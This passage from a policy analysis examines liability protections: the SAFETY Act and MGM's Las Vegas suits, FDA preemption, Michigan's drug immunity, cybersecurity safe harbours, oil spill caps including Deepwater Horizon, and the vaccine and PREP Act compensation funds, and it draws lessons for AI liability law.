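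MGM, which owned the hotel and the concert venue, had no SAFETY Act approval for either. But DHS had certified some services of the festival's security contractor, Contemporary Services Corporation, less than six months before the shooting, according to Claims Journal (2018). In July 2018 MGM sued hundreds of victims, asking federal courts to declare that it was not liable to them. It argued that the contractor's protection extended to the contractor's customer (Los Angeles Times, *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors, claiming a Sept. 11-era terrorism law*, 2018).

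This argument had some support in DHS's regulations, which bar claims against a seller's customers over the performance of an approved technology. But many victims were suing over the hotel's security, not the contractor's work at the concert. The Act also applies only to an "act of terrorism", and DHS responded to the lawsuits by saying that its secretary had not declared the shooting to be one. MGM's complaint, which Justia hosts, referred to "acts of mass violence" instead. A lawyer who specialises in the Act told the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting* that MGM was interpreting it far too broadly.

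The courts never ruled on the question. MGM agreed in October 2019 to pay up to $800 million to settle the victims' claims, and later dropped its lawsuits. A law firm's note on JD Supra describes those lawsuits as the only known cases in which anyone had used SAFETY Act certification as a defence.

The episode shows the danger of letting an official decide after a disaster whether the protection applies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly decides whether an accident counts as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, but it applies published tests of radiation and injury. The secretary has more discretion and seems to have no deadline. Until the secretary decides, neither the company nor the victims know which law governs the claims.

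### Why device approval bars claims and drug approval usually doesn't

Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) protects makers of medical devices very differently from makers of prescription drugs, partly because the statutes are worded differently. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) explains that Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, or courts can infer that it meant to. The 1976 law on medical devices expressly bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them. Congress never passed such a clause for prescription drugs.

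*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was using it to open a patient's artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most thorough device review, which took an average of 1,200 hours. After approval, the manufacturer needed the FDA's permission to make changes that affected safety. The Supreme Court held that a jury verdict against the approved design or label would amount to an extra state requirement, so the patient could not sue over either. Patients can still sue when a manufacturer has broken the FDA's rules, if state law imposes the same duty.

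Most devices never go through this review. Their makers only have to show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, a check that used to take the FDA about twenty hours. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the shorter check did not bar claims about a device's design, because the FDA had compared the device with an older one without reviewing whether its design was safe.

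Device makers therefore get strong protection only if they go through the thorough review. The SAFETY Act is less strict because DHS can count similarity to an already designated technology as evidence for approval, and the resulting designation carries the same kinds of protection as any other.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) had the opposite outcome, although the FDA reviews new drugs at least as thoroughly as high-risk devices. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after an injected anti-nausea drug entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger, but she argued that the label should have ruled out the injection method. A Vermont jury awarded her about $7 million. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict, partly because FDA rules allowed Wyeth, the manufacturer, to strengthen its warning without waiting for approval. Manufacturers also know more about their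 drugs than the FDA does, and the Court thought that lawsuits could reveal unknown risks. Wyeth would have had a defence if it had produced clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

Makers of generic drugs must copy the brand-name label and cannot change it on their own, so the Supreme Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients could not sue them for inadequate warnings. A patient's right to compensation can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or the generic. This result is hard to defend as policy, but it follows from the sensible principle that approval should protect a company more when the company cannot change the product afterwards. An AI developer that can update its model at any time is more like Wyeth than like Medtronic.

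### Michigan's immunity for drug makers

A state can give FDA approval more weight than federal law does. In 1995 Michigan made drug manufacturers immune from product liability claims if the FDA had approved the drug and its label, and the manufacturer had complied with that approval. The immunity did not apply if the manufacturer had bribed the FDA, or had withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the agency's decision.

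Claimants could hardly ever use the second exception. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that policing fraud on the FDA was a federal matter, and in 2004 a federal appeals court concluded that Michigan claimants could not rely on the exception unless the FDA itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court divided equally on the question in 2008, leaving it unresolved. A state that shields companies from liability because they have federal approval may therefore be unable to remove the protection from a company that obtained that approval by fraud.

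Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because the drug increased the risk of heart attacks. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims across the country, but Michigan residents mostly got nothing because of the state's immunity for drugmakers. Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023, with effect from February 2024 (these dates need checking against the statute).

Michigan seems to have gained little in safety. Drug companies sell the same products everywhere, so they were not going to make a drug safer or more dangerous because one state deferred to the FDA. Supporters also hoped to keep drug companies in the state, but Pfizer announced in 2007 that it would close its large research site in Ann Arbor. Pfizer may have had many reasons for closing it, but a company does not have to be located in a state to benefit from that state's immunity.

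### Cybersecurity laws that name a standard

A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence to tort claims over a data breach if it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The law lists the frameworks it accepts, including those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. What a company must do to qualify depends on its size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. Having a programme is voluntary, and a company without one is no worse off than it was before the law.

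The defence covers claims that poor security caused the breach, but not claims that the company broke a contract, such as a promise to a business customer to encrypt its records. Other states have copied the idea with variations, and a drafter should check the details against the current statutes.

| State and year | What the company gets | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A defence to tort claims | Must follow a recognised framework |
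| Utah, 2021 | A defence to several kinds of claim | No protection if it knew of a threat and did not act within a reasonable time |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | No protection for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Iowa, 2023 | A defence to tort claims | Similar to Ohio's |
| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages | Only for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with simpler rules for the smallest |

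In 2024 Tennessee went further, protecting companies from class actions over cybersecurity incidents unless they were grossly negligent or worse, without requiring them to follow any standard. That year Florida's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected companies in substantial compliance with a standard, saying it could leave consumers' data less secure.

There is very little evidence about how these laws work in court. No well-known judgment has depended on whether a company's programme met Ohio's conditions. This may be because most data breach cases end early, when a court finds that the claimants have not suffered a real injury or the parties settle. A company also has to prove the defence with evidence about its security, so it may still face the expensive part of a lawsuit. It is just as unclear whether the laws have led companies to improve their security, since customers,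 insurers and federal rules also push companies towards the same frameworks.

### When the standard or the product changes

A condition that was demanding when a legislature wrote it may be too easy to meet ten years later. Ohio deals with this by giving companies a year to adopt any revision of the framework they follow. But this helps only if the organisation responsible for the framework revises it quickly enough to keep up with attackers. Utah's rule on known threats is a useful addition, because it stops a company from relying on an old standard while ignoring a danger it has discovered.

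The SAFETY Act handles ageing less well. A designation lasts five to eight years, but according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Designations*, any technology deployed during that period stays protected for as long as it is in use. A stadium's scanner could still be covered twenty years later, when it might face explosives that nobody had thought of when DHS approved it. DHS argues that companies will not invest without lasting protection. This argument makes sense for a scanner that the seller cannot easily recall, but much less sense for software that the seller can update remotely.

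After an update, the product in use may no longer be the one that officials reviewed. Under an early version of the SAFETY Act regulations, a seller lost its protection automatically if it made a significant change without approval. Companies complained that a claimant could later portray almost any routine change as significant, and the American Bar Association proposed that protection should end only for products deployed after DHS gave notice. DHS largely agreed. A seller now has to report only changes that take the technology outside the description in its approval. If DHS does not respond within sixty days, the change counts as approved.

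The present rule gives sellers certainty, but much depends on how the description is worded. If DHS describes a product as "software that detects explosives in X-ray images", the seller could replace the detection model without telling anyone. A narrower description could specify the model's version and minimum detection rate, so that replacing the model would trigger a new review. That would be a burden for a company that updates its model every month. Sixty days without an official response would also be a poor substitute for testing the new model.

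### When the reviewer relies on the applicant

Regulators rarely have the time or money to repeat a company's tests. DHS can commission its own studies of a technology but does not have to, and it can rely on the seller's data. The FDA also bases most drug approvals on trials that the manufacturer paid for.

The case of Evolv Technology's AI weapons scanner suggests that government approval may be weak evidence of how well a product works. DHS designated the scanner under the SAFETY Act in 2022, and Evolv announced that designated products had undergone "rigorous use and review". In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of misleading customers about how well the scanner detected weapons. It alleged that the scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student at a school. School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, which reportedly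 led to a false alarm rate of 50%. Evolv agreed to a proposed settlement that would ban it from making unsupported claims. In June 2026 the company announced that DHS had also designated its bag scanner (Evolv Technology's *Evolv eXpedite™ Achieves SAFETY Act Designation* (2026)).

None of this shows that Evolv misled DHS. The complaint concerned its marketing, and a scanner can miss some knives and still be useful against terrorists with guns or bombs. But a school could easily have taken the designation as proof that the scanner would find any weapon.

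A company with a lot to lose by lying to the regulator may still lie if it is unlikely to be caught. Under the SAFETY Act, DHS treats the entire application as confidential, even the fact that a company applied, though a court can order disclosure. A victim would have to prove that the company deliberately deceived DHS in documents that only the company and DHS have seen. Legislatures could make lies easier to detect by requiring tests from a laboratory that the company does not choose, and by giving claimants access to the application once they have a plausible case. They could also let lawsuits continue, as with prescription drugs, so that someone outside the regulator has a reason to look for what it missed.

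### When paperwork replaces care

Cybersecurity standards often require written policies, risk assessments and training records, because these are easier to check than whether an attacker could break in. A company can buy a set of policies and file them away. Protection that depends on published documents is even easier to earn without taking care. American courts have repeatedly rejected boilerplate warnings under the securities rule, such as a statement that a risk might arise when the company knew it already had.

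Ohio deals with this by requiring the company to follow its written programme as well as have one, and to prove in court that it did. A law could go further and require evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as records of how quickly the company fixed known flaws, or the results of outside experts' attempts to break into its systems. For a small business that previously did nothing, even a basic checklist may prevent some breaches, and the Texas law reflects this by requiring little more than password rules and staff training from the smallest companies. In return, these companies are protected only from punitive damages, so their customers can still recover the cost of a breach that the checklist failed to prevent.

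## Deciding what forfeits the protection: oil spills

A company that qualifies for a liability cap can still cause an accident through its own misconduct, so the law has to specify which misconduct forfeits the cap, whose misconduct counts and who has to prove it. Under US oil spill law, a polluter can lose its cap because a contractor broke one safety rule, whereas under the treaties that cover tankers in most other countries, a shipowner almost never loses it.

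### How easily a company can lose its cap

An intent test protects companies most, because claimants have to prove that the company meant to do the damage, which is hardly ever true of an accident. A recklessness test also covers a company that knew damage was likely and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence usually means an extreme departure from reasonable care, whether or not the company realised the danger. A test based on breach of a safety rule protects companies least, because claimants only have to show that a breach caused the accident.

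Whose conduct counts matters just as much. Most accidents begin with a mistake by someone far below the board, so a test that covers only senior managers' conduct will rarely remove a liability cap.

Suppose a spill does $2 billion of damage, and the company's liability is capped at $75 million but it has enough assets to pay in full. If *f* is the chance that a court removes the cap, the company's expected payment, in millions of dollars, is 75(1 − *f*) + 2,000*f*. The chances below are invented.

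| What removes the cap | Chance of losing it | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.1% | $77 million |
| Recklessness by senior managers | 2% | $114 million |
| Gross negligence by any employee | 25% | $556 million |
| Breach of a safety rule by any employee or contractor | 70% | $1.42 billion |

The same $75 million cap saves the company over $1.9 billion under the first test and less than $0.6 billion under the last. A test based on carelessness gives the company a second reason to take precautions, because it keeps its cap if a spill happens anyway.

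### The Oil Pollution Act

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Act makes the "responsible party" strictly liable for removing the oil and for damage, including lost profits and harm to natural resources. This party is generally the owner or operator of a ship, or the company that leases an offshore site. The Congressional Research Service lists three defences: an act of God, an act of war, and the conduct of certain third parties. A company that blames a third party must also prove that it handled the oil with due care and took precautions against the third party's foreseeable acts.

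The US Code sets these basic caps, which officials must adjust for inflation at least every three years:

| Source of the spill | Cap |
|---|---|
| Single-hull tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $3,000 per ton or $22 million, whichever is greater |
| Double-hull tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $1,900 per ton or $16 million, whichever is greater |
| Other ships | $950 per ton or $800,000, whichever is greater |
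| Offshore facility, such as a well | $75 million, plus all removal costs |
| Onshore facility or deepwater port | $350 million |

The liability cap for a 50,000-ton tanker would be $150 million with a single hull and $95 million with a double hull, so the owner of the safer ship risks less. Inflation adjustments have been uneven. A summary by the Environmental Law Institute lists a cap of $1,000 per ton for other ships but still $75 million for offshore facilities. Regulators later raised the offshore cap to about $168 million in 2023 (this needs checking).

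Those responsible for ships over 300 gross tons must prove that they can pay up to their liability cap, usually through an insurer or another guarantor. Most offshore operators must prove that they can pay an amount between $35 million and $150 million (these thresholds need checking against the Act).

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund backs up the companies by paying for urgent clean-up and some damage. Most of its money comes from a tax on each barrel of oil. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the tax lapsed in 1994 and returned in 2006, when the fund held $485 million. By the end of the 2024 financial year it held $9.6 billion. The tax, by then 9 cents a barrel, expired again on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS. A drafter would need to check whether Congress has since renewed it.

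A company loses its cap if either of these was a proximate cause of the spill:

- gross negligence or wilful misconduct
- a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation.

The conduct of employees, agents and nearly all contractors counts against the company. The company also loses the cap if it fails to report a spill it knows about, refuses to give reasonable help with the clean-up, or disobeys a clean-up order without good cause. These three conditions are worth copying because they give a company a reason to behave well after an accident, when it can still reduce the damage.

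The Act also lets states impose additional liability, so a company that keeps its federal cap may still owe more under state law.

### The tanker conventions

The United States has not joined the treaties that govern tanker spills in more than 120 other countries. IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) reproduces their texts. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the shipowner is strictly liable, with exceptions for events such as war and sabotage. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance up to its liability cap, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. They generally cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer or the salvors.

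The treaties set caps in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth very roughly $1.40. An owner owes at most 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus 631 SDR for each additional ton, up to a total of 89.77 million SDR. The cap for a 50,000-ton tanker is about 32.9 million SDR, or $46 million, which is less than half the basic American cap for a double-hull tanker of that size.

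Victims can recover more than this because the companies that receive the oil pay for further cover. Anyone who receives over 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year contributes to the 1992 Fund, which raises the total available for one spill to 203 million SDR. Countries can also join a Supplementary Fund that raises it to 750 million SDR.

If the 50,000-ton tanker does 300 million SDR of damage, the owner's insurer pays 32.9 million, the 1992 Fund pays 170.1 million and the Supplementary Fund pays the remaining 97 million. In a country that has not joined the Supplementary Fund, victims receive about two-thirds of their losses. By 2025 the funds had paid about $1 billion over nearly 160 incidents, while the nuclear industry's pool has never had to pay a claim.

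The shipowner loses its cap only if the damage resulted from its "personal act or omission". It must also have intended the damage, or acted recklessly and with knowledge that such damage would probably result. (Illinois's SB 3444 has a broadly similar test for AI developers, who would lose their protection for causing harm "intentionally or recklessly".)

Courts have not always applied the treaty test as shipowners expected. The tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002 and polluted a long stretch of coast. In 2016 the Spanish Supreme Court ruled that the master's recklessness was enough to remove the cap, and held both the owner and its insurer liable for more than the treaty amount. This is hard to reconcile with the word "personal" in the treaty test, since the master was an employee.

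Shipowners and insurers lobbied for a clarification, and in 2021 the treaty countries adopted one through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. IMO's *Unified Interpretation on the test for breaking the owner's right to limit* describes the test as "virtually unbreakable". Gross negligence is not enough to break the right, and the conduct of the master and crew is irrelevant. *The IMO's unified interpretations of the LLMC and CLC Conventions* (2023), a law firm's article republished by the ship insurer Gard, calls the interpretation binding. But the rule it cites only requires countries to take such agreements into account, and the IMO accepts that national courts have the final say. English courts, at least, seem unlikely to follow Spain. In *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft v Samskip Multimodal*, a 2026 collision case, both sides agreed that the right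 to a cap under a similar treaty was virtually unbreakable.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for almost three months.

The Oil Pollution Act made BP liable for all the removal costs but capped its liability for damages at $75 million, unless it forfeited the cap. BP waived the cap. It may not have given up much, because it would have lost the cap anyway if it or its contractors had been grossly negligent or had caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule. BP also needed the government's goodwill to keep drilling in American waters.

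The court case over gross negligence was about a different law, the Clean Water Act, which imposes a penalty for each barrel spilled. These penalties go to the government and are separate from compensation. The maximum was $1,100 a barrel, or $4,300 if there was gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) found both, mainly because of one test. Before leaving the well, the crew had to check that the well's cement would hold back the oil and gas once seawater replaced the heavy drilling mud. The pressure readings conflicted, which meant the test had failed, but BP's supervisor on the rig treated it as a success. About an hour later, a BP engineer in Houston told him, in effect, that the test could not have been a success. Neither of them stopped the removal of the mud, although they still had about 36 minutes to do so.

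Congress had not defined gross negligence. BP argued that a company had to be aware of the risk and indifferent to it, while the government argued that an extreme departure from reasonable care was enough. The court agreed with the government, then found that BP's employees had been reckless anyway. A drafter could avoid much of this argument by defining the term in one sentence.

BP settled with the federal government and five Gulf states for about $20.8 billion, and a court approved the deal in April 2016. (The barrel count and the settlement figures here need checking against the court record.)

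| | Oil Pollution Act | Clean Water Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Clean-up and compensation | Punishment and deterrence |
| Most BP could owe | Removal costs plus $75 million, if it had kept its cap | $3.5 billion, or $13.7 billion with gross negligence |
| Why BP owed more | It waived the cap | The 2014 finding |
| Main sums in the settlement | $8.1 billion for natural resources | $5.5 billion |

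The settlement also included $4.9 billion for the states' economic losses. The Clean Water Act maximums are based on a spill of 3.19 million barrels, as the court ruled in January 2015. Before that ruling, lawyers had estimated that the penalty could reach $18 billion, according to JD Supra. BP's $5.5 billion penalty was about $1,720 a barrel, which the government could not have won without proving gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

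The case also shows that a company's liability can depend heavily on whose conduct counts as its own. For the Clean Water Act penalty, the court attributed the two employees' recklessness to BP. It thought their conduct was bad enough for punitive damages too, but an earlier appeals decision allowed those only if the misconduct came from company policy or involved a policy-making official. The judge plainly disliked this distinction, remarking that oil and gas under pressure presumably behave the same way no matter who misreads the test. Under a test like the one in the tanker conventions, BP would probably have kept its liability cap, because neither man was senior enough for his mistake to count as the company's own.

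The court also changed its mind about whether breaching a certain safety regulation could remove the cap. The regulation required a well's cement to prevent any release of fluids into the sea. In 2012 the court held that a breach could not remove the cap. It reasoned that the rule amounted to a ban on oil spills, so relying on it would tend to get around the Act's requirement that the breach be a proximate cause of the spill. In 2014 it decided that such a breach could remove the cap. If companies forfeit the cap by breaching a rule that requires a result instead of a precaution, even a careful company may have no cap after a spill.

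Transocean relied on an older law that caps a shipowner's liability at the value of the ship after the accident, plus any freight it is owed. Since the rig was at the bottom of the Gulf, the cap would have been very low. The court refused to apply it, partly because Transocean knew that it had not properly trained its crews to send escaping gas overboard.

### What a smaller company would have paid

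BP could afford to waive its cap. Suppose a similar spill costs $5 billion to clean up and causes $15 billion in damage, and the company responsible has no partners or useful insurance.

| Company's assets | Pays with the $75 million cap | Pays without it | Unpaid without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $18 billion |
| $10 billion | $5.1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
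| $100 billion | $5.1 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |

Losing a cap deters a company only if it has assets above the cap to lose. The cap makes no difference to the smallest company, because the removal costs alone would bankrupt it, so proving gross negligence would not get victims any more money. The $150 million of financial security that it might have to hold would hardly help, and in 2010 the trust fund could pay at most $1 billion for one spill (this needs checking). Victims of Deepwater Horizon were lucky that the well belonged to one of the world's largest companies.

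Partners can reduce this problem. Anadarko, BP's co-lessee, was also potentially liable under the Oil Pollution Act and did not waive its cap. It played little part in running the well, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) set its Clean Water Act penalty at $159.5 million, about $50 a barrel (this figure needs checking).

### Deterrence against certainty

A cap that a company can easily lose preserves more of the deterrent effect of liability, but makes it harder to predict who will pay what. Under the tanker conventions, the owner can deposit the capped sum with a court, which shares it among the claimants in proportion to their losses. Claimants need to argue about the owner's conduct only if they want to remove the cap. In the Deepwater Horizon case, the ruling on gross negligence took more than four years and the final settlement with the government took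 almost six, although BP paid many private claims earlier. The trial did, however, produce a detailed public account of what went wrong.

Shipowners' main argument for a nearly unbreakable cap is that it keeps insurance affordable. The IMO explains that the countries negotiating the test for breaking the cap tied it to the "wilful misconduct" for which an owner would lose its insurance cover. The owner therefore loses its cap and its insurance in roughly the same circumstances, which leaves victims to pursue an owner whose only asset may be a sunken ship. The problem is milder under the Oil Pollution Act because, although wilful misconduct gives the guarantor a defence, gross negligence removes the cap without releasing the guarantor.

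A company's cap and its insurer's cap can be separate, which weakens the insurance argument. The Civil Liability Convention lets an insurer deposit the capped sum even when the owner has lost its own right to a cap. The insurer can therefore price that fixed amount even if the owner can easily lose its protection. The Prestige judgment probably alarmed insurers so much because it made the insurer liable above the cap as well. A drafter could make a grossly negligent company pay above the cap from its own assets, while keeping the insurer's obligation fixed and requiring the insurer to pay victims even after wilful misconduct. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the company. Companies that want insurance above the cap would still have to pay more for it.

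### Whether liability reduced tanker spills

Large tanker spills became much rarer after Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, but the biggest drop came earlier. ITOPF, the tanker industry's spill-response organisation, counts about 25 spills of more than 700 tonnes a year in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s (these averages need checking).

The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hull tankers by 2015, and a similar international rule followed. Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011 that a double hull reduces the average size of a spill by 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in barge accidents (these figures also need checking). Double hulls can hardly explain the larger drop before 1990, but they may explain much of the decline since then, because smaller spills are less likely to exceed 700 tonnes. Satellite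 navigation, port inspections and an international safety management code all arrived or improved over the same period, so liability's share of the remaining decline is hard to estimate.

Spills also became rarer outside the United States, where owners almost never lose their liability caps. This suggests that making the cap easier to lose was not the main cause of the decline, but the evidence is weak because many of the same tankers, with the same safety improvements, sail both to American ports and elsewhere. Offshore wells are a slightly better test because they had the same forfeiture rules but no double-hull requirement. Those rules did not prevent Deepwater Horizon, but we can't tell from one disaster in twenty years how many others they prevented.

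## Compensating victims outside the courts: vaccines and emergency countermeasures

A nuclear operator or oil company with a liability cap must still pay claims up to that cap, and its victims may have to sue for the money. A legislature can instead shield the company from lawsuits and pay victims from a public fund. Such a fund is usually *no-fault*, so claimants have to show what injured them but not that anyone was careless.

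Victims who claim from a compensation fund instead of suing have an easier case and a payer that is unlikely to go bankrupt, but they give up the chance of a larger jury award and the power to make the company hand over documents about what it knew. The United States runs one fund for routine vaccines and another for products used in public health emergencies. The vaccine fund now pays most claimants, whereas the emergency fund has paid very few, so comparing them helps show how such a fund should work.

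### Why Congress replaced the lawsuits

In the late 1970s and 1980s, television programmes alarmed American parents about injuries from childhood vaccines, especially DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The Supreme Court later reported that DTP makers faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

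Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress had better evidence of a threat than it would have for the airlines in 2001, because vaccine makers had already stopped selling.

The programme now covers 16 types of vaccine, up from 6, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The Act probably helped keep vaccine makers in the market, but higher prices for newer vaccines and large government purchases must have helped too.

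### A claim step by step

Suppose a woman develops Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, three weeks after a flu vaccination. She cannot sue the vaccine's maker or the nurse who gave it for more than $1,000 until she has gone through the programme. She must file a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, generally within three years of her first symptom. Her injury must also be serious enough, which usually means it lasted more than six months.

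Government doctors review her medical records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the Secretary. A *special master*, a court officer whom the judges appoint for four years, then decides the claim. There are eight special masters, the most the Act allows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

The woman's best chance of compensation is through the Vaccine Injury Table, a regulation that lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must begin. For example, anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, must begin within four hours. The table lists Guillain-Barré syndrome for flu vaccines if it begins between 3 and 42 days later, so the special master presumes that the vaccine caused hers. The government can defeat the claim only by proving that something else probably caused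 it.

If her injury were not on the Table, or had begun too late, she would have to prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. For this she would need:

- a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury
- a logical sequence of cause and effect
- a plausible interval between the two.

If she wins, she receives her medical costs, her lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, but no punitive damages. If she had died, her estate would have received a fixed $250,000. Congress has never raised the two $250,000 sums, and inflation since 1986 has cut their value by about two-thirds. The programme also pays her lawyer's reasonable fees, and can do so even if she loses, provided she had a reasonable basis for the claim. Her lawyer may not charge her anything more.

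The money comes from a trust fund financed by a tax of 75 cents on each dose. Combined vaccines are taxed once for each disease they prevent. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, about fifteen times what the programme spent that year, and the fund now earns more from interest than from the tax.

Either side can appeal to a judge and then to a federal appeals court. Once the case is over, the woman can accept the result and give up her right to sue the maker, or reject it and sue. She can also leave the programme if the special master has not decided within 240 days.

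### What Bruesewitz v. Wyeth closed off

The right to leave the compensation programme and sue is worth much less than it seems. Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she began having seizures within a day of a DTP vaccination in 1992. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, one month after the government had removed her type of seizure disorder from the Table. They lost, rejected the judgment and sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, arguing that the company could have sold a safer design of the vaccine.

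The Act bars claims over side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the maker prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design exists. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to two. The majority reasoned that almost any side effect is avoidable with a different design, so the parents' reading would leave the word with no work to do. On its reading, the Act takes the design as given and bars every claim that the maker should have chosen another one. (The details of the case, and the lawsuit figures above, need checking against the opinion.)

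People who leave the programme can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning, but courts presume a warning was adequate if it met the FDA's requirements. In practice, someone injured by a properly made vaccine with an approved label can get compensation only from the programme.

### What the programme pays, and how long it takes

Claimants filed 30,096 petitions between 1988 and 1 August 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme. Of the 26,670 petitions decided, half succeeded, and claimants received about $5 billion. For petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, the programme compensated about two people for every million doses distributed.

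The success rate has risen from 28% in the ten years to 2015 to 77% in the next ten. KFF attributes part of the rise to the Table's expansion in 2017 to cover shoulder injuries from badly placed injections. The earlier rate was also unusually low because the special masters dismissed thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism, after finding no credible evidence that they do.

About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. Some of these claimants were presumably ill for other reasons. Compensating them is a predictable drawback of a generous causation rule, and it makes the number of awards a poor measure of how dangerous vaccines are.

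The programme's main failure is its long waiting times. A petition takes two to three years on average. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) gives a median of 777 days for recent settlements, more than three times the 240 days after which a claimant may leave the programme. The slowest took ten years. New petitions rose by 62% between 2015 and 2025, to 1,301, but the number of special masters stayed at eight.

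The programme is also less efficient than its reputation suggests. Over its whole history, 89% of the fund's payments have gone to claimants and the rest to lawyers, which is close to Ball's estimate that victims receive about 85% of the money. But in the 2025 financial year, claimants received only 69%. The average award had fallen from over $900,000 in 2000 to about $138,000, probably because of shoulder injuries, which cost less to compensate but still need a lawyer. These percentages exclude the cost of the special masters and the government's lawyers.

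Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Health Secretary and a longstanding critic of vaccines, promised in 2025 to overhaul the programme, but the changes so far have mostly been marginal. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut its list of vaccines recommended for all children. This could affect the programme, which covers vaccines the CDC recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. A federal court put the new list on hold in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. In October Kennedy opened a government clinic to study reported vaccine injuries and proposed paying doctors to report them, according to The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. Bills to add special masters and raise the award limits have not advanced.

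### The PREP Act and its separate fund

Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act, in 2005 because it feared that companies would not make vaccines and drugs for a pandemic or a biological attack if people could sue over them. The Health Secretary activates the Act's protection from lawsuits by declaring a threat and listing the products covered, called *countermeasures*. The Covid-19 declaration, which runs until the end of 2029, protects makers, distributors and healthcare providers from nearly all claims for losses the products cause.

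The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company:

- acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose
- knew it had no legal or factual justification
- disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

A victim generally cannot use the wilful misconduct exception against the maker of an FDA-regulated product unless the government has already taken enforcement action over the same conduct. (These conditions need checking against the Act.) A claimant, chellee, calls the exception "virtually impossible to use" in the blog post *The Two-Part Government Shield*, which seems right. Drafters of AI legislation have since borrowed the wilful misconduct test to protect AI auditors.

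Instead of suing, people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. To see how it differs from the vaccine programme, suppose a man develops Guillain-Barré syndrome after a Covid-19 vaccination. He and the woman who had the flu vaccine each have $60,000 in unpaid medical bills and $90,000 in lost earnings, and each applies fourteen months after the injection.

| | Flu vaccine | Covid-19 vaccine |
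|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Three years from the first symptom | One year from the injection |
| Proof of cause | Presumed from the Table | "Compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" |
| Who decides | A special master, with appeals to the courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Who pays a lawyer | The fund | The claimant |
| Source of the money | A tax on each dose | Yearly funding from Congress |
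| Most the claimant could receive | $400,000 | Nothing, because he is too late |

If the man had applied in time and proved his case, he could have received his medical costs and part of his lost earnings, but nothing for pain and suffering.

### What happened to the Covid-19 claims

The countermeasures programme received 491 claims in its first decade and had four employees when the pandemic began. It then received more than 13,000 claims in about four years, according to *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. At first claimants had to send their claims by post, and staff typed them into the system.

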